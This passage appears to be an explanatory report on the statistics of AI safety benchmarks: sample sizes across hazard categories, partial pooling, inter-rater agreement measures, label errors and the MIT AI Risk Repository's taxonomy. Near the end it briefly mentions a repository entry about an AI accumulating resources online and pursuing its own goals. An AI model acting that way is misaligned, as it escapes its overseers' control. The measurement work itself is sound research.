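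Outsiders can't find this out by splitting the category afterwards. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, developers receive only a grade report from the official test, because a list of failed prompts would compromise it. They can see individual results from a separate practice set, but each violation is counted under the prompt's hazard, even if the response contains a different one. For example, if a system responds to a request for a defamatory article by explaining how to commit a crime, its defamation score gets worse. On its French results page, MLCommons warns that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a system is safe.

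Later versions have kept the 12 hazards. Version 1.1 added French, with another 1,000 official prompts per hazard. By mid-2026, MLCommons had a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), some of which use images. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives a total of 59,624 prompts for the whole family of benchmarks. MLCommons has used its additional prompts to cover facets, namely language and method of attack, rather than to split the hazards.

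### False alarms among 314 categories

Small samples also make harmless categories look dangerous, and a longer list of categories makes this more likely. A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. An evaluator who runs one test per category should therefore expect 0.6 false alarms with 12 harmless categories and 15.7 with 314.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing any request in each of 314 categories, and an evaluator tests it with 18 independent requests per category. The model will typically fail to refuse about two requests in a category. But there is an 87% chance that it will fail to refuse six or more in at least one category, which is a measured refusal rate of 67% or lower. An evaluator who writes about the worst category will then be reporting a difference that arose by chance.

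The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This limits false alarms, but here it also makes real problems much harder to detect. Without the correction, the evaluator would flag any category with at least five failures out of 18. (Because failures come in whole numbers, this rule gives about nine false alarms across the 314 categories rather than 16.) With the correction, the threshold rises to nine failures. If the true refusal rate in one category has dropped to 60%, the evaluator would detect the drop 91% of the time without the correction and only 26% of the time with it. The evaluator must therefore either investigate several false alarms or miss most real problems of this size.

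### Borrowing strength from similar categories

Splitters can reply that evaluators can use data from related categories to help estimate each one. If a model refuses about 90% of requests in most kinds of fraud, that is evidence about how often it will refuse requests in another kind. Partial pooling uses this evidence by moving each category's estimate toward the average for related categories. The less data a category has, the further its estimate moves.

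*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that does this for tests of accuracy. Applied to safety, the number of failures in a category follows a binomial distribution, and the categories' true failure rates come from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *y* failures in *n* items, the estimate for a category is:

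estimate = (*a* + *y*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

The average failure rate across the sibling categories is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the information they add is equivalent to *a* + *b* extra test items. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 18, the average is 10% and the siblings add the equivalent of 20 items.

| Failures in the category | Rate on its own | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 18 | 0% | 5.3% |
| 6 of 18 | 33.3% | 21.1% |
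| 333 of 1,000 | 33.3% | 32.8% |

In a full analysis, the evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from the results for all categories. If the results vary no more than chance would explain, *a* + *b* is very large and every category's estimate is close to the average. This prevents many false alarms. In the example of 314 identical categories, pooling would move the estimate for the category with six failures most of the way back to 10%.

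The reduction in sample size can be large. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a related model, a mixture of several beta distributions, to repeated attempts at questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam. With five attempts per question, its estimates stayed close to a reference based on 80. But these estimates described performance over a group of questions, and learning how failure rates are spread over a group takes much less data than learning which member has the highest rate.

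Pooling is most dangerous for a rare and severe category that differs from those it is pooled with. Suppose a developer groups biological weapons with several other crimes, and the model fails on about 1% of requests about the others. Let *a* = 2 and *b* = 198, so the other crimes together count as 200 items. If the model fails on six of 18 requests about biological weapons, the raw rate is 33%, which would alarm anyone reading the 18 answers, but the pooled estimate is 8/218, or 3.7%.

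A result with no failures is more misleading, because nothing in it looks odd. With no failures in 18 biological weapons items, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15% when the category is analyzed alone and 2.2% under the pooled model. The additional confidence comes entirely from questions about other crimes.

The calculation assumes that, before seeing the results, the developer had no reason to expect one category to differ from the rest. Developers usually do have reasons to expect this of biological weapons, such as special filters or specialist knowledge in the training data. A mixture of beta distributions helps with the six failures. If the model assumes that 5% of categories come from a group with an average failure rate of one third (*a* = 2, *b* = 4), the pooled estimate rises from 3.7% to about 33%. The mixture hardly helps with the clean result, because a category without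 failures looks the same as the safe ones. Evaluators should therefore leave severe categories out of the pool and give each one enough items to be estimated separately.

### Moving tests to the weak spots

Evaluators can give some categories more items than others. An evaluator with AIR-Bench's budget of 5,694 items could start with ten per category, which uses 3,140, and divide the remaining 2,554 among the 25 categories with the worst results. Each of these would get 102 new items, enough for a margin of about 6 points at a 90% refusal rate. The final estimates for these categories should use only the new items, because the poor first-round results that got them selected were partly due to chance. The overall average must give each category its original weight, or the extra tests of weak categories will lower it.

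*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) automates a similar idea and combines it with partial pooling. The evaluator tests the model on each item repeatedly and stops once its behavior on that item is clearly consistent. The evaluator stops testing a group of items once the estimate for the group is precise enough. The remaining tests go to items on which the model behaves inconsistently and groups with very uneven results.

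This uses a budget well when the aim is a precise average, but it is less suited to rare failures, because a category in which a model almost always refuses looks consistent from the start. If a model gives dangerous help in 5% of cases, it has a 60% chance of refusing all of the first ten requests, and an evaluator who then moves on will miss the problem. For severe categories, a stopping rule should depend on the upper limit on the failure rate. An evaluator who wants assurance that the rate is below 1% has to test at least 299 items, even if the model refuses every one.

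### Generating more items

Perhaps the most obvious reply is that *N* isn't fixed. Language models can write test items for almost nothing, so an evaluator could have 1,000 for each of 314 categories, or 314,000 in total, which is feasible for short text prompts.

Generated items may be near copies of each other. An appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' report lists "prompt perturbation bulking", or inflating the number of prompts through small changes, among the ways a benchmark can fail. It suggests stating how many original prompts and templates there are. Miller similarly recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. An AIR-Bench leaf would then be reported as "18 prompts in about six clusters".

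Repeating questions also reduces variance only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Giving two versions of a model the same items and comparing them item by item often helps more. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this improves the precision of the comparison as much as doubling the number of items would, but it doesn't make either version's own score more precise.

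Grading is the harder problem. Automatic judges make mistakes, and adding items doesn't average out the mistakes if they all go in the same direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that AI evaluations normally either give no uncertainty or run statistics on the judges' raw scores. It offers corrections that combine many automatic grades with a smaller number of human ones. But a judge may be accurate about fraud and poor at recognizing useful advice on nerve agents, so each category may need its own correction. With 314 categories, even 30 human grades in each would add up to 9,420. Generating items therefore moves part of the shortage from prompts to expert graders.

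### Writing fine and reporting coarse

The easiest solution is to write tests at one level and report results at another. Test writers can work through all 314 leaves of AIR 2024 so that they don't forget housing or romance fraud, then publish scores for the 45 categories above them, with about 127 prompts and a margin of 5 points in each. They lose nothing as long as they keep the leaf label with every item. Spreading prompts evenly over the leaves may also make the broader scores slightly more precise than choosing prompts at random would.

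A broader score can still hide poor performance in a single leaf. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the raw count for every leaf, such as "6 failures out of 18", without a percentage or a ranking. Readers can then see which leaves to investigate, and are less likely to treat a difference of two failures as a finding. Zeng and colleagues publish all their prompts, responses and grades, so others can regroup the results or fit a pooled model. MLCommons can't do the same with AILuminate's official prompts, because it keeps them secret.

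Severe leaves need separate treatment, which reduces the number of items available for other categories. Suppose an evaluator with 5,694 independent items picks ten leaves, such as biological weapons, for which a failure rate above 1% would be unacceptable. At 299 items each, these leaves use 2,990 items, more than half of the total. The other 304 leaves then have about nine items each, too few to report separately. If the remaining items were instead spread over 45 broader categories, each would have about 60, and the margin of error at a 90% refusal rate would widen from 5 points to nearly 8.

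## Whether raters can tell the categories apart

All these margins of error assume that every item is in the right category. Whoever writes a test item usually labels it too, but for an incident report or a record of an agent at work, a rater has to read it and choose a label. If two careful raters often choose different labels, a category's score depends partly on who labeled the items, and adding more items doesn't fix this.

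### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters put in the same category. It can overstate how well raters tell the categories apart, since raters who guess will also agree some of the time. If two raters each mark a random 95% of requests as harmless and the rest as harmful, they will agree on about 90.5% of the requests.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater puts in category *i* and the second in category *j*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the total shares that the two raters put in category *i*. Then:

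observed agreement *p*ₒ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢᵢ

chance agreement *p*ₑ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, uses an example Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Each parent in 200 couples chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. The table gives the share of children for each combination of the two parents' answers.

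| | Mother: type 1 | Mother: type 2 | Mother: type 3 | Fathers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father: type 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Father: type 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Father: type 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Mothers' total | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The parents agreed on 0.44 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 70% of the children. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 41%, so kappa is 0.29/0.59 = 0.492.

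Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For unordered categories, *D*ₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ, averaged over the items, with each item weighted by its number of labels. *D*ₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. If the pool has *n* labels, of which *n*ᵢ are in category *i*:

*D*ₑ = 1 − Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1))

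The parents gave 400 labels, 220 for type 1, 120 for type 2 and 60 for type 3. *D*ₑ is therefore 0.586, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.586 = 0.488, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing labels, as long as an item has at least two labels.

Both measures, as given here, count every disagreement equally. If some confusions are worse than others, an evaluator can give each pair of categories a cost *w*ᵢⱼ, with no cost for agreement:

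weighted kappa = 1 − (Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ)/(Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ)

For ordered levels such as severity, a common choice is *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)², which weights a three-level disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-level disagreement.

### Items with several labels

Kappa and alpha in these forms need one label per item, but many AI incidents fit several categories. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified what companies, courts and regulators reportedly did after AI incidents. Their taxonomy has 32 subcategories, and a record can have up to five labels. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two raters share by the number that either of them used:

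*J* = |*X* ∩ *Y*|/|*X* ∪ *Y*|

Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger because its chatbot invented a refund policy. If one rater files this case under "court interventions" and "financial remedies" and another files it only under "financial remedies", *J* is 1/2.

Two indexes summarize agreement across many records. The mean index averages *J* over the records, so each record counts equally. The pooled index divides the total number of shared labels across all records by the total number that either rater used, so records with more labels count for more.

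Two annotators independently labeled 300 of the 6,893 records. The mean index was 0.68 and the pooled index 0.66 (931 shared labels out of 1,417). The annotators chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records (27%), but exact matching is a strict test because each annotator used about four labels per record and a single difference makes two sets unequal.

The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, so Popchanovska and colleagues treated each subcategory as a separate yes-or-no question about every record and calculated 32 kappas. The kappas averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.17 to 1.

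### Do fewer categories mean better agreement?

Merging two categories can never lower raw agreement, which reaches 100% when only one category is left. Raters who agreed before the merge still agree, and any disagreements over which of the two categories applies disappear.

Kappa behaves differently because merging categories also raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappa often rises after a merger, but Warrens proved that in any nontrivial table with three or more categories, at least one merger of two categories raises it and at least one lowers it.

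The proof uses a condition that Hubert Schouten published in 1986. Merging categories *i* and *j* raises kappa if and only if:

(*p*ᵢⱼ + *p*ⱼᵢ)/(*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ) > (1 − *p*ₒ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

The left side is how often the raters confuse these two categories, divided by how often they would confuse them by chance. The right side is the same ratio for all the categories together. Merging two categories therefore helps if the raters confuse them more than usual, after allowing for how common the two categories are. The next table applies this test to the parent categories.

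| Types merged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Confusion ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 41% | 0.30/0.59 = 0.508 (all pairs) | 0.492 |
| 1 and 2 | 82% | 74% | 0.12/0.33 = 0.364 | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 80% | 58% | 0.10/0.17 = 0.588 | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 78% | 50% | 0.08/0.09 = 0.889 | 0.560 |

Merging types 1 and 2 gives the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. Parents confused these two types more often than any other pair, for 12% of the children, but both types are so common that chance alone would have produced 33%. Parents confused types 2 and 3 for only 8% of the children, but that is nearly as many as chance would produce, so they could hardly tell these two types apart.

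The theorem holds because 0.508 is a weighted average of the three ratios, whose numerators add up to 0.30 and whose denominators add up to 0.59. Unless every pair has the same ratio, at least one ratio must be above that average and at least one below it. If the ratios are all equal, no merger changes kappa.

Repeated mergers can raise or lower kappa on the same data, depending on which categories are merged. Warrens also uses a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and their sons, in five categories, with a kappa of 0.182. Two sequences of mergers each reduce the table to two categories. One merges the last two categories, then adds the third and then the second, which raises kappa to 0.255, 0.329 and finally 0.406. The other merges the first and third, then the second and fourth, then adds the fifth to the first and third, which lowers kappa to 0.179, 0.162 and finally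 −0.282.

A taxonomy's designers could therefore try mergers until one raises their kappa. Warrens warns against merging on statistical grounds alone, since the new categories may be more reliable but make less sense. Suppose raters often can't tell requests for help with a biological weapon from questions by students of infectious disease. Merging the two would probably raise kappa, but a model should refuse the first kind and answer the second, so the merged category would be useless for testing refusals. A high confusion ratio is a reason to look at two categories, but the decision to merge them depends on whether they differ in cause, test, result or response.

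A single kappa can also hide low agreement on one category. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, recommends reporting a separate kappa for each category, calculated by merging all the other categories into one. The overall kappa is the average of these, each weighted by its 1 − *p*ₑ. One of the paper's examples compares the religion of 2,574 people at age 16 with their religion in 2004. The overall kappa is 0.668, but the separate values are 0.861 for Jewish, 0.763 for Catholic, 0.707 for Protestant and 0.357 for "none or other". These figures measure how many people changed religion rather than how well raters agree, but the arithmetic is the same. The Jewish category hardly affects the overall kappa because few people in the sample were Jewish, which gives it a weight of only 0.047, compared with 0.495 for the Protestant category.

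### Rare categories

Splitting produces rare categories, and raw agreement on a rare category is almost meaningless. The table shows how Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators used three of their 32 subcategories on the 300 records.

| Subcategory | Both used it | Only one used it | Neither used it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and law enforcement interventions | 50 | 8 | 242 | 97.3% | 0.91 |
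| Environmental impact management | 10 | 0 | 290 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 9 | 290 | 97.0% | 0.17 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same raw agreement, but the annotators agreed on 50 of the 58 records that either of them linked to courts and on only one of the ten that either linked to conflicts of interest. One annotator used the conflict label three times and the other eight times, so chance agreement is (3/300)(8/300) + (297/300)(292/300) = 96.4%. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.964)/(1 − 0.964), or 0.17. Someone who never used the label would have matched the second annotator on 292 of the 300 records, or 97.3%, compared with 97.0% for the first annotator.

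For safety evaluation, kappa is more useful than raw agreement, because evaluators need to know whether raters pick out the same few requests that involve nerve agents. Raters can agree 97% of the time largely because most requests have nothing to do with nerve agents. Some researchers regard a low kappa in such cases as a defect of the measure, because raters who agree that often seem to deserve a better score.

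Rare labels don't always have a low kappa, as the row for environmental impact shows. But a few records decide the result, so the 0.17 is very uncertain. Still, the disagreement doesn't look random. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, label all 6,893 records, and it used the conflict label on six. The second annotator used it on all six, and the first on only one. Perhaps the first annotator understood the label more narrowly.

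Those six records were in the sample because the researchers included every record from subcategories with fewer than ten, and at least ten from each of the others. This is good practice, since a random sample of 300 would probably have contained none of the six. The kappas therefore describe a sample in which rare labels are more common than in the full collection.

### What studies of AI risks and incidents found

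The evidence on whether people can apply AI risk categories comes mostly from small studies that measure different things. Li and colleagues label each unsafe record in ATBench by source of risk, type of failure and resulting harm. They asked three graduate students to label 50 of these records independently, then compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final ones.

| Facet | Labels available | Matches with the final labels | Range across the students |
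|---|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 8 | 84.7% | 82–86% |
| Type of failure | 14 | 67.3% | 60–72% |
| Resulting harm | 10 | 84.7% | 80–88% |

These figures are for matches with an answer key, so they don't measure how often the students agreed with each other. If their errors were independent, two students would both match the key on about 45% of the records for type of failure (0.673²), although they might sometimes agree on a wrong label.

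If all the labels in a facet were equally common, correcting for chance would give agreement of 0.82 for source, 0.65 for failure and 0.83 for harm, so chance doesn't explain the lower figure for failure. The number of labels might, although source and harm have different numbers of labels and the same agreement. Li and colleagues think that the types of failure are closer in meaning, which seems plausible, but three facets are too few to separate this explanation from the number of labels.

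Their audit of the whole benchmark is better evidence that a coarse judgment can be easier. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 records and changed only five "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, but they changed 165 of the finer labels, on 129 of the 497 unsafe records. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which probably made them less likely to disagree. Each record was also generated to be either safe or unsafe, so real cases would presumably be less clear.

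*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of children and AI, points the other way. The researchers collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents, and two coders independently labeled a random 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, but kappa was only 0.58 for the yes-or-no question of whether an incident was a plausible worst case in which the harm was still unconfirmed. The coders agreed less on that question than on the harm categories, even though there are 11 categories for harm to the individual child alone. Deciding what could plausibly have happened is harder than recognizing a privacy violation, even when there are only two options.

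Whether these figures are good depends on the convention. On a widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was stricter and accepted firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff and treat every finding about types of failure as provisional. Yet several of their policy proposals rely on those findings. For instance, they argue for special assessments before schools use AI, partly because "contextual norms violation" is the most common failure among incidents that threaten public safety. That label and its neighbor, "governance noncompliance", were among the hardest for the coders to tell apart.

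Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, 2026) tested a reporting scheme for security incidents, such as attacks that poison a model's training data. Three of them described five incidents using open tags, and the overlap between their tags, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident, with a mean of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Because there were only five incidents and the three coders had helped design the scheme, the test was enough to find confusing questions but not to estimate how well outsiders would use the scheme.

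MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) is the most direct attempt to compare several taxonomies on the same cases. Two experts independently classified ten incidents in five ways: severity, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, domain (seven categories) and subdomain (24). They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of labels, against which eight language models were scored.

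The experts' weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity, based on ten ratings per incident, and 0.56 for the AI Act level. Having fewer categories did not seem to make labeling easier for the models. The Act has only a handful of levels, yet four of the eight models had negative kappas on it, and it was the only classification on which the models did much worse than the experts. For the 24 subdomains, the models that fell short of the experts did so by about ten percentage points, or one incident.

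The pilot used only ten incidents, too few to show how much agreement drops between broad domains and narrow subdomains. Each incident changes agreement by ten percentage points, and at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no cases. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study.

MIT also reports that several models "met or exceeded" the human baseline, but that baseline is how often the experts agreed with each other, while the models' scores are how often they matched the consensus. Suppose two experts agree on 60% of incidents and settle the rest by adopting one of their two labels. The average expert then matches the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matches it 65% of the time beats the 60% baseline but is worse than the average expert. Popchanovska and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their model with each annotator separately. The pooled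 Jaccard index was 0.76 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, against 0.66 between the two annotators. This is good evidence that the model's labels are within the normal range of human opinion, though not that they are correct.

A small study with four or six classes can easily produce a kappa near 1, but that kappa isn't comparable with these results. Suppose two raters sort 20 items into four equally common classes and always agree. Kappa is 1, but the 95% upper limit on their rate of disagreement is 14%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.81. Raters in a small study also have fewer pairs of classes to confuse. Four classes make six pairs and six make 15, while MIT's 24 subdomains make 276 and AIR 2024's 314 leaves make 49,141. Items that the researchers wrote or picked as typical of each class are easier to classify than items taken from the news, and raters who designed the scheme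 together share unwritten rules. Some kappas, like the one for AIR-Bench's automatic judge, don't measure agreement on the choice of category.

### Vague boundaries, thin information and real overlap

Low agreement doesn't by itself show that a taxonomy is too fine, because the definitions may be vague, the raters may not have enough information, or an item may belong in two categories. Evaluators can often find the cause by going back to the disputed items. If a clearer rule settles the dispute, the definitions were vague. If the raters agree after reading more about the case, they had too little information. If each rater accepts that the other's label is also right, the categories overlap.

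A vague boundary needs a written rule, preferably with difficult examples. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote several such rules. For example, when a company switches off a chatbot after an incident, the shutdown counts as a "system restriction", and coordinating the company's response counts as "incident response". But neither the annotators nor the model had these rules during labeling. The rules might have improved agreement on some of the neighboring subcategories, which was mediocre, with kappas of 0.71 for restrictions on a system, 0.67 for limits on its use and 0.70 for access management.

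Written guidance can also contradict itself. In the same paper, one rule puts a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory actions and reserves financial remedies for payments such as voluntary compensation and court-ordered damages. But a worked example puts a data protection authority's $10 million fine under both categories. The annotators, who had neither the rule nor the example, agreed well on financial remedies, with a kappa of 0.89. Raters who followed the written guidance might have agreed less.

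Some evidence suggests that clarifying the instructions works. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the reasoning behind the models' mistaken AI Act ratings and propose five clarifications. With all five, Opus 4.6 at least matched the experts' baseline on every taxonomy. The test used the same ten incidents that had prompted the clarifications, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. If two categories remain confusing after several attempts to define them, and nothing depends on the difference, merging them is reasonable.

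Neither rules nor mergers help when raters have too little information. For 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, the reports didn't contain enough information for the coders to say what kind of harm the child had suffered. The remedy is to find more sources or to let raters answer "not enough information". This answer should be separate from "other", which is for cases that raters understand but can't place. Evaluators should also publish how many items received this answer, because raters tend to disagree about unclear items, and leaving them out makes agreement look better.

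Information can also be lost before the raters see it. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators read only lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from one news article per incident. When another model compared 375 of these statements with the articles, it judged 86.7% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, so a company's claim to have done something might appear as fact. Two annotators can agree about such a statement and still both be wrong about the incident.

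Real overlap is common in lists of harms. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses MLCommons' 12 hazards to test Arabic language models. Its definition of sex-related crimes includes distributing intimate media without consent, and its definition of privacy covers revealing sensitive personal information without consent. A request for help publishing an ex-partner's intimate photographs fits both definitions, so training can't teach raters which one is correct.

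Evaluators can let raters choose both labels, or add a facet so that raters answer a different question with each label. MIT suggests scoring how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident instead of choosing one. This keeps more information, but raters have to agree on seven scores. Evaluators can instead use a tiebreaking rule. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a harm to autonomy because the student lost their liberty and suffered no bodily injury. Such a rule makes the labels consistent, but someone who later searches the physical harms for dangerous police encounters won't find the case.

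In a taxonomy with several levels, confusing two leaves of the same parent may matter less than confusing two parents. Weighted kappa can give partial credit when raters choose different leaves of the same parent. Suppose two raters sort 100 items into investment fraud, romance fraud, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and each uses every label 25 times. They choose the same leaf for 70 items, different leaves of the same parent for 26, and leaves of different parents for four.

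| How disagreements count | Observed disagreement | Disagreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference between leaves counts in full | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Leaves of the same parent count half | 0.17 | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| Only differences between parents count | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The raters can clearly tell fraud from weapons, and a score for each parent would be reliable. The middle figure is harder to interpret because the half credit is arbitrary. It also treats confusing chemical with biological weapons as no worse than confusing two kinds of fraud, although the two kinds of weapons need different experts. Reporting the first and last figures is more informative. The last won't always be higher than the first, because moving up to the parent level merges categories and Warrens's theorem therefore applies.

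### What mislabeling does to scores

The most direct effect is on counts. In Popchanovska and colleagues' sample, GPT-5-mini put 18 of the 300 records under "societal impact assessment", one annotator put 29 there, and the other put 38. A report on how often organizations assess the social impact of their systems after an incident could therefore give a figure twice as high with a different labeler.

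Labeling errors can distort refusal rates and failure rates even more, especially in rare categories. Suppose an evaluator takes 2,000 requests from real traffic, of which 100 seek help with biological weapons and 1,900 are medical questions. The model gives a harmful answer to 40% of the weapons requests and 1% of the medical ones. A labeler puts 5% of each group in the wrong category, regardless of how the model answered.

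| | True number of requests | True failure rate | Number with this label | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 100 | 40% | 190 | 20.5% |
| Medical questions | 1,900 | 1% | 1,810 | 1.1% |

The labeler is right 95% of the time, but the measured failure rate for weapons is only about half the true one. Five percent of the large category is 95 requests, as many as the weapons requests that the labeler got right. If *m* is the share of a category's items that belong elsewhere, and *f* and *g* are the failure rates of the items that do and don't belong, then:

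measured rate = (1 − *m*) × *f* + *m* × *g*

Here *m* is one half, so the result is halfway between 40% and 1%. Random mislabeling pulls the scores of different categories toward each other and hides the weak spots that fine categories are supposed to reveal. Collecting ten times as many requests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Kappa between the labeler and the true labels is 0.63 in this example, which is a better warning of the problem than the labeler's 95% accuracy.

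Mislabeling can also make categories appear to have different failure rates when they don't. If raters see the model's answer along with the request, they may be more likely to file an ambiguous request under weapons when the answer looks dangerous. This adds failures to the weapons category and inflates its measured failure rate. The easiest precaution is to label requests before anyone sees the answers.

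If experts carefully relabel a sample from each category, the evaluator can estimate *m* and *g* and solve the equation for *f*. In the example, this gives (20.5% − 0.5 × 1%)/0.5 = 40%. The sample has to include the large categories because the missing weapons requests are there. The correction becomes unreliable when *m* is large, since any error in the measured rate is divided by 1 − *m*.

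## How risk repositories merge and translate categories

Researchers, companies and governments mostly use different lists of AI risk categories, so someone has to work out which categories correspond before their results can be combined. The largest attempt to do this is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

### How MIT built its repository

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, excluding those about a single sector, place or type of risk and those not in English. Their searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Software that learned from their early choices put the documents most likely to qualify first, so they screened only 7,945, read 91 in full and kept 43.

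They then copied each document's categories and subcategories into a database, with the original wording and page numbers. Each entry is therefore a category from a source taxonomy, and a risk that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times. A framework that splits toxic content into 30 kinds contributes 30 entries instead of one. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the original 43 frameworks contributed about 770 entries, or 18 each, while nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600, or 67 each. So the total of 1,725 entries partly reflects how finely the sources split their risks.

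Slattery and colleagues based their own categories on a taxonomy by researchers at Google DeepMind that sorted language model risks into six broad areas. They tried it on 100 entries, revised it, and tried it on 100 more before coding the other 577. Many entries about unreliable systems, security flaws and failures of governance did not fit any existing category, so the team added new ones. The final seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

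The number of subdomains fell from 24 in the second draft to 22 in the third, then rose to 23 and back to 24, but the two lists of 24 differ. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain in the second draft but are one example under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" in the final list. The count rose to 23 when dangerous capabilities were split off from a subdomain about AIs that pursue their own goals, because a person could exploit those capabilities even if the AI had no goals of its own.

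A separate causal scheme records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. In the 2025 version of the repository, which had 1,612 entries from 65 documents, the most common combinations were a human deliberately causing harm with a deployed system (18%) and a deployed AI causing harm unintentionally (15%). Each question also has an "other" answer, which coders used for 20% of entries on cause, 31% on intent and 25% on timing. "Other" covers both entries that don't specify an answer and entries to which both answers apply. For example, an entry about the electricity, water and rare metals that generative models need is "other" for timing because the harm occurs both before and after deployment, so someone who searches for pre-deployment risks won't find it.

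### What three entries lose

The DeepMind list had separate categories for compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information and by correctly inferring it. The repository combines them in a single subdomain. But a model that repeats a medical record from its training data has a different fault from one that guesses a user's illness from questions about diet. Removing medical records from the training data would help prevent leaks but do little to prevent such guesses. The DeepMind list also marked leaking as an observed risk and inference as an anticipated one, and the merged subdomain loses this distinction.

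For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the 967 entries then in the repository into the seven domains, and compared its choices with the human coders' labels. One entry is about how AI-generated content can spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. The coders had put it under discrimination and toxicity, but GPT-4o put it under misinformation. Either choice leaves out two of the three harms, because Slattery and colleagues file each entry only under the most relevant category.

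The other entry is about anonymous actors' ability to accumulate resources online, and cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. The coders filed it under AI system safety, while GPT-4o filed it under malicious actors. Presumably the source's point was that an AI could get rich the same way, but a reader who sees only the extracted sentence would probably think of criminals.

GPT-4o matched the human coders on 83% of entries, and Rao and colleagues didn't regard most of the mismatches as clear errors. A single reviewer coded each entry and consulted the team on only some of them, so the human labels are not a fully reliable standard. Much of the detail lost in merging can be recovered because the database keeps the original wording. Anyone who needs to separate leaks from inferences can reread the entries in that subdomain and sort them.

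### Why multi-agent risks have their own subdomain

Slattery and colleagues' procedure allows a new category when entries don't fit the existing ones. The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, relies mainly on a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others, which probably prompted its addition. The argument for a separate subdomain is that AI agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

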